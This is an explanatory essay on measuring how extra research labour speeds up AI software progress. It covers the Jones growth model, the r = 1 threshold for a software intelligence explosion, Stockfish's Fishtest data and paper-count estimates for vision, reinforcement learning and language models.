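# Measuring how much additional research labour speeds up AI software progress

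## What software progress, research effort and returns to research mean

Developers improve AI systems partly by training them with more computing power and partly by finding better algorithms, data and training methods, which get more out of the same computing power. The second kind of improvement is called software progress. Researchers and engineers produce it, using computers to test their ideas. Economists and AI forecasters have written a small literature on how strongly software progress responds to the amount of work these people do. The basic question is how much faster an AI company's software would improve if the company doubled its number of researchers and kept the same computers.

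How much extra research labour speeds up software progress matters more now that AI systems do some of the research themselves. If the effect is strong, AI systems working on AI could make progress accelerate without new hardware, a scenario that forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If the effect is weak, the time experiments take or the growing scarcity of new ideas would soon limit what these systems could add, and the speed-up would fade. Past progress doesn't directly show how strong the effect is, because AI companies were hiring people and buying chips at the same time as their software improved.

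### Efficiency and effective compute

The usual measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency (A), the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a company needs 100 units of training compute this year to reach a certain score on a test. Next year, with cleaner data and a better training recipe, it needs 25, so its algorithmic efficiency in training has risen fourfold. If the company also triples its hardware and trains its next model on 300 units, those units do what 1,200 would have done under the old recipe. The model's effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is therefore 1,200 units. Effective compute has risen twelvefold, with a factor of three from hardware and a factor of four from software.

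*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. The training time needed for a model to predict text as accurately as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The pace for current models is much less certain. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI guesses that it is about tenfold a year for the whole of training, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

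Training efficiency differs from efficiency in inference, which means running a finished model. A technique that halves the compute needed to run a model may not reduce the compute needed to train it. Treating A as a single number is also a simplification, since an innovation can save a larger fraction of the compute in big training runs than in small ones.

### The Jones model

Most estimates rest on an equation from the economics of growth. Leading models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow at a permanently higher rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified version. For AI software it reads:

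growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

Here R is research effort, the input that research labour (L) and experimental compute (K) produce together. Experimental compute is the computing power used for testing ideas, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. The constant θ (theta) only sets the scale, and the parameters of interest are the two exponents.

The parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda), is the percentage rise in the current pace of discovery when research effort rises by 1 percent. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. For example, when two teams work on the same improvement to a training method, the team that finishes second adds little. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by 41 percent, and doubling the pace takes four times the effort.

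The difficulty exponent, β (beta), describes how quickly percentage gains in efficiency get harder as efficiency rises. Once efficiency (A) has doubled, the same effort yields half the percentage growth it did before if β = 1, and an eighth if β = 3. If β = 0, a fixed team could keep up the same percentage growth forever, as the older models assumed.

Some papers write φ (phi) for 1 − β. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) uses both forms and explains what each shows. With φ, the left side of the equation is the absolute increase in A instead of its growth rate. A positive φ means that past discoveries help researchers make the next step, though if φ is below 1, they don't help enough to keep percentage growth constant. A negative φ (β above 1) means that even steps of equal absolute size get harder.

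The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Suppose λ = β = 0.5, so that r = 1, and a company permanently doubles its research effort. The pace of improvement immediately rises by 41 percent. But the company then reaches harder improvements sooner, so the growth rate gradually falls back to what it would have been without the doubling. A ends up at 2^r times the level it would otherwise have reached, which is twice in this example. The immediate speed-up therefore depends on λ, while the long-run gain in A depends on r.

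How long it takes to reach the long run depends on β and on how fast the field moves. Jones gives a formula for the time in which half of any excess growth disappears. For an economy whose productivity grows at 2 percent a year when its long-run rate is 1 percent, that takes 14 years if β = 3 and 203 years if β = 0.2. The time is much shorter for software. In the software example above, if efficiency triples each year along the normal path, the same formula gives about a year for half the extra speed to disappear.

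The company in the opening question is in a slightly worse position than this, because it doubles only its labour. With experimental compute fixed, R increases by less than a factor of two, unless experiments contribute nothing. The gain in efficiency from extra labour alone defines the labour-only returns, and the opening question is about these returns.

### The steady-growth shortcut

There is a quick way to estimate r without knowing λ or β. Take logarithms of both sides of the Jones equation and ask how each side changes over time:

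change in the log growth rate of A = λ × (growth of R) − β × (growth of A)

If A grows at a steady rate, the left side is zero, so λ times the growth of R equals β times the growth of A, and

r = λ/β = (growth of A) / (growth of R)

If a field's efficiency doubles every year while its research effort quadruples, r = 0.5, because each doubling of efficiency takes two doublings of effort. The shortcut is popular because it requires only two growth rates.

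The shortcut of using the ratio of growth rates as r is exact only on a balanced growth path, where both rates are constant. The ratio is higher than the true r when progress is slowing down, because the left side of the equation above is then negative, and too low when progress is speeding up. In the extreme case, a laboratory that stopped expanding would still improve for a while, and the shortcut would divide that improvement by zero growth in effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show that the shortcut works tolerably well outside steady growth when effort rises without reversals and λ is large. When λ is small it can be badly wrong, and in their chess-engine data it overstates r almost threefold.

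Even on a steady path, the ratio r is only as accurate as the growth rates used to calculate it. If research effort triples every year, r is 0.63 when efficiency doubles each year, the low end of Ho's range. It is 2.1 at his central guess of a tenfold yearly increase, and 3.6 at the high end. Cunningham and colleagues consider the historical record smooth enough to use the ratio as a benchmark, but they do not expect it to hold once AI systems start to change the pace of research, which is the situation people most want to forecast.

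### Why r = 1 is a threshold

So far someone outside the equation decides how much research effort there is. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest version. A company has a fixed stock of computers, c, and runs AI researchers on them. When software makes those researchers twice as efficient, the same computers do twice as much research, so that R = c × A. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

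growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

and the exponent λ − β settles the matter. If λ is larger than β, which is to say if r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, improvements get harder faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows down.

The table gives the months that each successive doubling of efficiency takes, if λ = 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

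| Doubling of A | r = 0.5 (β = 2) | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 2 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 12 | 3 |

At r = 0.5 improvement never stops, but the fifth doubling takes sixteen years. At r = 1 growth is exponential, as it might have been with a growing human workforce. At r = 2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to about 41 months, at which point A becomes infinite in the equation. This can't happen in reality, so some limit outside the equation presumably takes over first.

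Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, but how sharply it does so depends on the separate exponents. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is again 2, but the first three doublings now take 12, 10 and 8.5 months, and all the doublings together take 75 months instead of 41.

This reasoning depends on several assumptions. One is that R rises one for one with A. Epoch AI warns in its article that progress probably depends on experiments as well as thinking, and better software elsewhere may not greatly reduce the resources those experiments need. If a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises research effort by only e percent, the condition for acceleration becomes r × e > 1. Progress in a field with r = 2 and e = 0.4 would slow down. Also, most measurements are of training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run depends mainly on inference efficiency.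 Better training can help too, by making each copy more capable, but the two effects need not be the same size.

The exponents need not stay constant either. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 percent of the theoretical maximum, it can improve by at most a factor of two. AI systems that are good mainly at such work would speed up progress for a while, and then progress would stall. However, the calculation holds hardware fixed, and a company that earned money from better software would buy more hardware. Hardware and software together could therefore produce accelerating growth even with r below 1.

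### What other industries look like

Economists had measured β in other fields before anyone tried it for AI. The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), divides the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers and calls the result research productivity. Under the older growth models, this ratio should stay constant. According to the 2017 working-paper version, the effective number of researchers in the United States rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth gradually declined, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed.

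Assuming λ = 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which A rises. For the whole US economy, the published figure is about 3.1 (the draft had 3.4), which makes r about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a quarter. Returns look lower for crops. The draft's estimates of β for corn range from 4.5 to 7.2, which puts r at roughly 0.14 to 0.22.

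Computer chips are the main exception. Transistor density grew by about 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 percent, so β is only 0.2 and r, with λ = 1, is about 5. Doubling density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which people often cite as a sign that ideas are running out. But research productivity fell quickly because research effort grew so fast, and effort grew fast because better chips were worth so much. Output per researcher in AI could likewise fall sharply even if returns to research are high.

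Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the US data with a fuller statistical model, which allows for random ups and downs in productivity, and obtained r of about 0.25. This is close to the shortcut's 0.27, which comes from dividing productivity growth of 1.41 percent a year by growth in research inputs of 5.15 percent. But their separate estimates of the exponents were 1.33 for λ and 5.42 for β, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51, and they could not reject the possibility that λ is zero. The data alone therefore do not establish that the growth in researchers had anything to do with the growth in productivity. The estimate of r assumes that it did, which most people believe for good reasons that come from outside this dataset.

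### Why the record cannot assign the credit

Both series in the US data mostly rise, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes their exponents hard to estimate separately. Erdil and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for the effective number of observations, which is to multiply the actual number by 1 minus the square of the correlation. By this rule, some 67 years of data carry about as much information about the separate exponents as 3 independent observations. The Jones equation has three unknowns (θ, λ and β), so even without noise, determining them takes four measurements of A. Many kinds of software have only two, one at the start of a period and one at the end.

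AI adds a further difficulty, because research effort has itself two main ingredients and they have grown together. Among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and efficiency in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, about threefold. Round all of these to three and suppose that effort is a weighted product of the two inputs:

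R = L^s × K^(1 − s)

where s is the weight of labour. If labour and compute both triple each year, R triples each year whatever s is. The shortcut then gives r = 1, and this looks like a finding. But it says nothing about s, and the opening question turns on s. Doubling labour with compute fixed multiplies R by 2^s, and so, at r = 1, it eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^s too. If s is 0.9, the company that doubled its researchers ends up with 87 percent more efficiency than it would have had. If s is 0.1, it gets 7 percent. Both fit the historical record perfectly. Analysts often fill the gap with labour's share of research spending, assuming that companies spend their money where it does most good. The weighted product also presumes a particular elasticity of substitution, namely 1; below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output however much of the other a company has.

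Progress may also affect research effort. Companies hire when a field looks promising, so a burst of easy discoveries can draw in researchers who then seem to have caused it. Econometricians deal with this by finding an instrument, something that changes the amount of research but affects progress in no other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for their chess data and found none they trusted more than the assumption that research effort was independent of how promising the field was.

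The estimate of r also depends on whom we count as the input to AI progress, which could be the staff of a few companies or everyone who publishes on machine learning. Narrow groups usually start small and grow faster, so a narrow count gives a lower r for the same progress. If some of the measured gain in efficiency comes from training at larger scale, as Ho argues, crediting the whole gain to research effort makes r too high.

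More years of the same data would help little, because the inputs would still be moving together. An estimate needs data from a period when they did not move together.

If a project logs its tests day by day, an analyst can see how effort rises and falls over weeks and months and check whether progress follows, which isn't possible with only two measurements a decade apart. The analyst can then estimate λ and β separately, although the log doesn't rule out reverse causation.

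Companies also have a reason to use more computing per researcher when computing gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages. How much they do so indicates how easily one input can replace the other, provided that nothing else changed what they wanted to buy.

Random assignment would give the cleanest evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly give some teams more people and others more experimental compute, then compare what the teams achieve. They concede that this is expensive, and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, which costs less. A company could spend even less by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be informed guesses, because nobody has run that experiment.

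A sudden change in one input comes closest to the opening question of doubling the researchers overnight. AI labour may now be providing such changes. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). If other inputs had stayed constant, the following months would be a natural experiment in what extra labour does. But newer models and more chips arrived at the same time, so any before-and-after comparison has to separate their effects from those of the added labour.

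## The Stockfish chess engine: progress with a complete log of tests

At least one well-known program, the chess engine Stockfish, has a day-by-day log of its research. Stockfish is open-source, so anyone can read the code and propose a change, and it plays better than any human. Since 2013 its developers have tested changes on a shared public system called Fishtest, which records the result of every test. Erdil and colleagues combined this log with measurements of the engine's strength to estimate λ and β separately, with much smaller errors than they could get for the US economy.

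### How the developers measure progress

To change Stockfish, a developer writes a patch, a small alteration to the code, and submits it to Fishtest. Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains that volunteers' computers then download the current engine and the altered one and play them against each other. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* forbids bundling several ideas into one test. An ordinary patch must first pass a match of fast games, in which each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and then a second match with six times as much thinking time. The server keeps checking the score and stops each match once the result is clear enough either way, so the number of games is not fixed in advance.

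Clear results take a lot of games. One patch that removed a few multipliers from the evaluation code needed 38,008 fast games and 91,232 slower ones. The new version won 10,234 of the fast games, lost 10,021 and drew the rest, a lead of about 2 Elo points. On the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64 percent.

Fishtest therefore gives an Elo estimate for every patch it tests. Adding up these estimates would exaggerate progress. Developers keep only the patches that pass, as a poster in the forum thread *ELO calculations can be confusing* points out, so the total would include lucky results but leave out unlucky ones. Erdil and colleagues avoided this by using 255 data points from the project's regression tests, which give Elo scores for whole versions of the engine.

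They then converted Elo into computation. Giving a chess engine more time makes it play better, so a gain in strength is worth some amount of extra computing. The formula they used is

efficiency gain = exp(Elo gain / 142.987)

which makes 99 Elo points equivalent to a doubling. For example, the Stockfish release notes for version 18, which came out in 2026, report a gain of up to 46 points over version 17. By this formula version 17 would need 38 percent more computing time to play equally well. Algorithmic efficiency (A) here refers to the computing used in playing, so it is a kind of inference efficiency. In the data it grew by 55 percent a year on average, with a conspicuous jump in 2020, when the developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions.

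Erdil and colleagues measured research effort (R) by the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day. The monthly average of this number grew by 23 percent a year.

### Fitting the equation

The Jones equation can be rearranged so that efficiency is on one side and effort on the other. Between any two dates,

A(later)^β − A(earlier)^β = β × θ × (R^λ added up over the days between)

Each pair of neighbouring measurements gives one prediction of this kind, because the log contains the number of tests for every day in between. Actual progress is irregular, so the model includes random shocks. Erdil and colleagues chose a family of distributions for these shocks that allows occasional large upward jumps, because with ordinary bell-curve noise the 2020 jump would be almost impossible and the fit would distort the exponents to accommodate it. They then used maximum likelihood estimation to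 find the values of λ, β and the noise parameters that make the observed history most probable. To estimate the errors in these values, they repeated the fit 100 times on resampled data.

The results are below, beside those that the same method gave for the US economy. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Stockfish | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelisation exponent (λ) | 0.39 (0.08) | 1.33 (0.82) |
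| Difficulty exponent (β) | 0.48 (0.07) | 5.42 (2.51) |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.25 (0.06, if λ is positive) |
| p-value for the hypothesis λ = 0 | 0.004 | 0.13 |

With these exponents, doubling the number of tests raises the pace of improvement by 31 percent, and doubling the pace takes almost six times as many tests. Each doubling of efficiency slows further percentage gains by 28 percent. A project that permanently doubled its testing would end up with an engine 77 percent more efficient than otherwise.

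The data separate λ and β fairly well, because the number of tests rose and fell while efficiency climbed. The standard error of λ is a fifth of the estimate, compared with three fifths for the US economy. The two estimates are still somewhat correlated. If their errors were independent, the error in r would be about 0.20, so the reported 0.15 implies that resampled histories with a high λ tend to have a high β too.

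The evidence that testing affects progress at all is weaker than it may appear from the p-value of 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data and used it to predict the rest. Letting λ vary made the later data about 16 times more probable than fixing it at zero. This is a slight advantage when spread over some 50 observations, and they think that additional controls or a different specification could overturn the finding.

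The steady-growth shortcut gives r = 2.4 (55 percent divided by 23 percent), which is far off here because Stockfish's growth was not steady. In the fitted equation, λ times the growth of effort is about 0.09 and β times the growth of efficiency is about 0.26, which implies that the pace of progress was falling by roughly 15 percent a year.

### How close to the threshold

A standard error of 0.15 gives an approximate 95 percent interval for r of 0.53 to 1.12, which includes the threshold of 1. If the error is normally distributed, there is roughly a one in eight chance that r is above 1, ignoring doubts about the data and the model. Epoch AI, whose researchers made the estimate, calls it weak evidence against accelerating progress, provided that AI research resembles improving chess engines.

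With exponents this small, whether the true value of r is above or below 1 makes little difference in the first few years, and progress would not look much like an explosion or a stall in either case. In a simple model where AI systems do all the research and the first doubling takes 12 months, the Stockfish exponents imply that each doubling would take 6 percent longer than the last, so the fifth would take 15 months. With the same λ and r at the top of the interval, each doubling would take 3 percent less time than the last.

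Epoch AI places more weight on this estimate than on the same paper's estimates for computer vision and mathematical solvers, whose medians are above 1, because the Stockfish data are better. Epoch AI could test the equation against a history with fluctuations for Stockfish, but had only a single average growth rate for efficiency in each of the other fields and so could not check whether the equation fitted. The Stockfish data also measure inference efficiency, which fits the threshold argument better than the training efficiency measured for computer vision.

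### The Elo conversion

The estimate of r depends on how many Elo points a doubling of computing time is worth. If the right number were 70 instead of 99, every measured gain would represent 1.4 times as many doublings of efficiency. The fitted λ would stay the same, β would fall by that factor, and r would rise from 0.83 to 1.17. r would equal its break-even value of 1 at about 82 points per doubling.

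The Elo gain from a doubling varies with thinking time. In the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a poster looked at several versions of another engine, Komodo, and concluded that going from 3 to 6 seconds per move added 90 points, while going from 30 to 60 seconds added 70. The games on Fishtest are fast, and a formula from the same thread gives about 93 points for the slower ones, so 99 is reasonable for the conditions in which the developers measure Elo. But someone who leaves the engine to analyse a position for a minute may have seen efficiency grow faster, which would mean a higher r.

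The Stockfish 17 release notes give another reason to suspect that a fixed conversion rate is inaccurate. According to the notes, a user upgrading from version 14 can analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. By the formula, a sixfold speedup requires a gain of 256 Elo points, yet the step from version 16 to 17 contributed at most 46. If a doubling adds fewer points as engines get stronger, the fixed rate understates recent gains. Part of the slowdown in the data would then be an artefact of the conversion, making the fitted β too high and r too low.

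### Are tests a measure of labour?

Doubling the number of developers would not necessarily double the number of tests, because each test needs a large amount of computing from volunteers as well as an idea from a person. If games last 60 moves a side, the two matches for the patch that removed a few multipliers took up to about 5,000 hours of processor time. Fishtest can spread such work over tens of thousands of processor cores, according to the Stockfish 16 release notes, but all the developers share them. Under the guidelines, people should not run too many tests at once, because this slows each one down. When the queue is full, another developer adds ideas without increasing the number of tests that finish.

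The number of tests is therefore a better measure of R, the joint product of labour and experimental compute, than of L, labour alone. Suppose again that R is a weighted product of the two, with weight s on labour. The returns to labour alone are then s × 0.83, but s cannot be estimated from the number of tests. If s is 1, doubling the number of developers eventually raises efficiency by 77 percent. If s is 0.5, it raises efficiency by 33 percent, and if s is close to 0 because computers are the only real constraint, it has almost no effect.

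Counting people instead would bring back the problem that Stockfish seemed to avoid, because the numbers of developers and testers grew nearly in step. The Chess Programming Wiki lists 162 developers and 1,130 testers, the volunteers who lend their computers, for June 2018, and 363 developers and 2,226 testers for July 2024. That is growth of about 14 percent a year for developers and 12 percent for testers, so it would be hard to tell from these figures which group was responsible for the progress.

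The count also mixes different kinds of work. Developers use Fishtest to tune numerical settings, check that simplified code doesn't weaken the engine, and try out new neural networks. Simplifications can pass with a slightly negative score, although Uri Blass, in the forum thread *Stockfish patches*, describes such cases as rare. Simplifying the code may make later improvements easier without adding any Elo at the time.

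Success also raises measured effort slightly and automatically, because only ideas that pass the fast match go on to a second test. If one idea in ten passes, 100 ideas generate 110 tests; if one in five passes, they generate 120. A productive month would then show 9 percent more testing even if nobody had worked harder, which pushes the estimate of λ up. But plainly bad ideas have an opposite effect, since they fail quickly and leave the computers free for more tests. The daily totals are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

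The count also omits the work of designing and training a new neural network before developers can test it. The current training process can use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, a different chess engine, whose own development took labour and computing that Fishtest doesn't record. If such outside help grew along with testing, the fit would attribute its effects to the tests.

### Promising periods and cheap feedback

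People may also test more when they expect to succeed. For example, the arrival of the neural network in 2020 gave developers many new things to try, which may have increased both testing and progress. The estimated λ would then be too high. But volunteers might also test more when progress stalls, which would make it too low. Erdil and colleagues accept that the bias could go in either direction and could overturn their finding that testing matters.

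Even a good instrument might not isolate the effect of labour. Suppose a volunteer connected a large cluster of computers for reasons unrelated to the state of the engine. The number of tests would jump, and any extra progress afterwards would be good evidence that tests cause progress. But the number of developers would not have changed, so this would be evidence about the value of computing, not labour. Measuring the effect of labour would require a sudden influx of developers while the computers stayed the same.

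Improvements are easier to test in chess engines than in AI training. Fishtest can detect very small ones: a patch that makes the engine 1 percent faster passes the ordinary tests 85 percent of the time. The developers know exactly what they want, which is to win games, and can try an idea on ordinary processors. A researcher who changes the way a large language model learns may need an expensive training run to see the benefit, and a gain in a small run may not appear in a large one. Extra people would presumably spend more of their time waiting for experiments, so labour probably accounts for a smaller share of the returns in AI training than in chess. It is harder to judge whether the total returns are also lower, because chess programming is an old field with one narrow goal, and AI researchers may have more untried ideas left.

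Fishtest also illustrates Epoch AI's warning that better software may not reduce the compute that experiments need. Its matches run at fixed time limits, so a more efficient Stockfish plays stronger games in the same time but doesn't let developers run more tests.

These qualifications can be omitted when the number is reused. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, takes its value of λ for software research from Stockfish. It describes the value of about 0.4 as a return to human labour, although the underlying data are counts of tests. It then multiplies this value by 0.35, because extra spending does not buy a proportional amount of extra labour, to get 0.14. At 0.14, doubling spending on software research speeds up progress by only 10 percent, compared with 32 percent at 0.4. *GATE* anchors only weakly to the chess result and lets users choose values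 up to 1, but it also applies the default of 0.14 to research on computer hardware.

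## Counting papers: vision, reinforcement learning, language models and solvers

Most kinds of software have no equivalent of the Fishtest log. In image recognition, for example, researchers have estimated how fast training efficiency rose on average over a decade, but nobody kept a record of the work behind it. Analysts therefore use a stand-in for research effort, usually the number of papers published in the field or the number of people who wrote them. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion often start from the resulting estimates of r, most of which are above 1.

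### One growth rate per field

Erdil and colleagues applied this method to four fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. The first two belong to AI. The other two are older kinds of problem-solving software, which they included because Epoch AI considers software in general the closest available proxy for AI research. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. SAT solvers look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Linear programming software finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints.

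For each field, they took one average rate of improvement from earlier research. They then counted authors in OpenAlex, a database that labels scholarly papers by subject. The computer vision count, for example, includes everyone who had published a paper labelled both "computer vision" and "deep learning". The doubling times below for the number of authors follow from the other figures.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Ratio of growth rates | Median r | 90 percent interval |
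|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The efficiency figures for computer vision measure training compute, while those for reinforcement learning measure how much practice a program needs. The figure for SAT solvers is especially rough. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the traditional two-year doubling time for chips with a study's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

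### What the prior contributes

One growth rate cannot determine the three unknowns in the Jones equation, let alone the size of the random shocks. Bayesian inference handles this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes before looking at the data. The computer then tries many combinations of values for the unknowns and gives more weight to those that make the observed improvement more probable.

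Erdil and colleagues wanted a prior that made r equally likely to fall above or below the threshold of 1. They gave λ and β the same half-Cauchy distribution, which allows any positive value, has a median of 1 and puts 90 percent of the probability between 0.08 and 12.7. The resulting prior for r also has a median of 1, and its 90 percent interval runs from 0.027 to 37.5.

For computer vision, the update shrinks this interval from a factor of 1,400 to a factor of three. One observation narrows it this much only because Erdil and colleagues also assumed a starting speed for each field, chosen so that steady growth in efficiency and the number of authors is the typical outcome. An r of about 1.45 then typically leads to the progress that computer vision made, while an r of 0.2 leads to much slower progress and an r of 10 to much faster progress. The update therefore mostly recovers the ratio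 of the two growth rates, as the steady-growth shortcut does. For computer vision, the two methods give 1.44 and 1.45.

The prior has more influence where efficiency doubled only a few times. Efficiency in linear programming doubled about three times in twenty years, compared with 13 times in ten years for computer vision. The median for linear programming is 1.08, down from the shortcut's 1.51. Erdil and colleagues warn that their choice of starting speed matters a good deal here, because the model tends to attribute slow progress partly to diminishing returns.

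The assumption of steady growth overstated r almost threefold for Stockfish, where progress was slowing, though it is reasonable when little else is known about a field. The averages for computer vision could hide a similar slowdown. The method also assumes that the number of authors affects progress, since the prior allows only positive values of λ.

### Language models and an exponent above 1

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), extended the method to language models. They counted papers, partly because more productive researchers tend to publish more. Their central estimate of r is about 1.26 for computer vision, with a 90 percent interval of 0.73 to 2.09, and about 1.89 for language models, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For reinforcement learning the interval is 0.38 to 2.71. The central estimates for all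 three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

Language models are the only one of the three fields whose whole interval is above 1. But these intervals cover only the uncertainty that remains if the model is right and the number of papers is a good measure of effort. The choice of what to count can matter by itself. Ho and Whitfill used the same OpenAlex labels for computer vision as Erdil and colleagues, yet their estimate is 1.26 instead of 1.44. If the number of papers per author rose by 10 percent a year, that alone would account for the difference. (Chan and colleagues describe Ho and Whitfill's data as a count of authors, so it is not entirely clear which they used.)

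The separate exponents look odd. Chan and colleagues calculate that the central estimates for the three fields average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped one another more than they duplicated one another's work. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such high values unrealistic. For Stockfish, λ was only 0.39, and a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020), which Erdil and colleagues cite, found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs.

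The most likely explanation is that the value comes from the prior. Under steady growth, the data constrain only the ratio of λ to β. Because the prior treats the two exponents alike, a ratio above 1 pushes λ up and β down. SAT solvers have the highest r in the table above and also the highest λ, 2.14, although there is no reason to think their developers are unusually good at working in parallel. For computer vision, the 90 percent interval for λ in the same analysis is very wide, from 0.29 to 6.02.

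A λ above 1 could also arise because experimental compute grew along with the number of papers, so that the fit attributes some of the effect of compute to the papers. We cannot distinguish this from the influence of the prior using a single growth rate.

The estimate of r may still be about right, since it depends mainly on the ratio of growth rates, but any result that depends on λ itself is unreliable. With exponents of 1.40 and 1.01, each doubling of efficiency would take a fully automated research programme 76 percent as long as the one before. With the same r and Stockfish's λ, each would take 93 percent as long, so progress would accelerate much more gradually.

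### Do papers measure labour?

A machine learning paper usually takes both people and experiments, so Ho and Whitfill treat the number of papers as a measure of research effort (R) rather than of labour alone. To get the returns to labour alone, they multiply r by labour's weight, which they estimate at about a third based on how OpenAI divides its spending. This lowers their estimates to about 0.42 for computer vision and 0.63 for language models.

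Chan and colleagues interpret the same estimates as returns to labour. On this reading, all three central values stay above the threshold, and the limits compute may impose are a separate question. They acknowledge that compute grew quickly throughout the period, which makes the estimates of r too high for a world where compute stops growing.

So the same data can give an estimate above or below 1, depending on what a paper represents. Counting authors instead would not resolve this, because compute also grew along with the number of authors.

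### Errors in the counts

Ideas also move between fields. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to work in computer vision. A count of language papers misses the people who did that work. How this omission affects r depends on how fast the neighbouring field grew. Suppose a field's authors double every year and its efficiency doubles one and a half times a year, so r appears to be 1.5. If half of the useful work takes place in a neighbouring field that grows by only 20 percent a year, the combined effort doubles 0.63 times a year, and the true r is 2.4. If the neighbouring field grew faster than the field itself, the true r would be below 1.5.

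But 2.4 is the return to doubling both fields. Doubling only the field's own researchers would bring half of that, or 1.2, which is less than the simple count suggested. The lower figure applies to a company that hires more people while relying on outside research. For such a company, the simple count is too high whenever the outside research was growing too. AI systems that did all the research could expand work in every relevant field, so the higher figure would suit them better.

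A count of papers also leaves out the people at AI companies who train models without publishing. This probably makes r too high, because the companies have grown faster than academic research. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that OpenAI's staff more than doubled each year between 2022 and 2025. Their second estimate counts only company staff and compute, which makes r too low because it leaves out the slower-growing universities, whose ideas the companies use. Academic ideas might deserve less weight, though, if many of them don't work at the scale of the largest models.

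Defining a field too broadly can also cause errors. A paper that applies a standard network to medical scans may be labelled computer vision, but it does nothing for training efficiency. If such papers multiplied faster than papers on methods, the count overstates the growth in research effort, and the estimate of r is too low.

The same is true if the quality of the average contribution fell. A booming field attracts newcomers, who may at first be less productive than the people already there, so twice as many authors may do less than twice as much useful research. Counting papers instead of authors helps if good researchers publish more, but makes the problem worse if people start splitting the same work into more papers.

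Errors in measuring efficiency matter as much. A single average doesn't show changes of pace, and Ho and Whitfill suspect that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, the ratio of growth rates underestimates r.

Most of these figures also describe training efficiency, but forecasters mainly want inference efficiency. The two have improved at similar rates where people have measured both. In image recognition, OpenAI found that the compute needed to run a system at a given level of performance halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and that the compute needed to train one halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that inference efficiency grows about threefold a year. That estimate excludes the effect of cheaper hardware and covers only open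 models, to limit the effect of competition on prices. Ho and Whitfill use about the same rate for training. Using inference efficiency instead of training efficiency would therefore change r little. Counting both would raise r but not double it, since some techniques improve both.

### Forethought's adjustments

The paper counts cover human researchers whose compute grew every year, whereas forecasters want to know about AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips. Two reports from the research organisation Forethought try to extrapolate from the first case to the second, largely by judgement.

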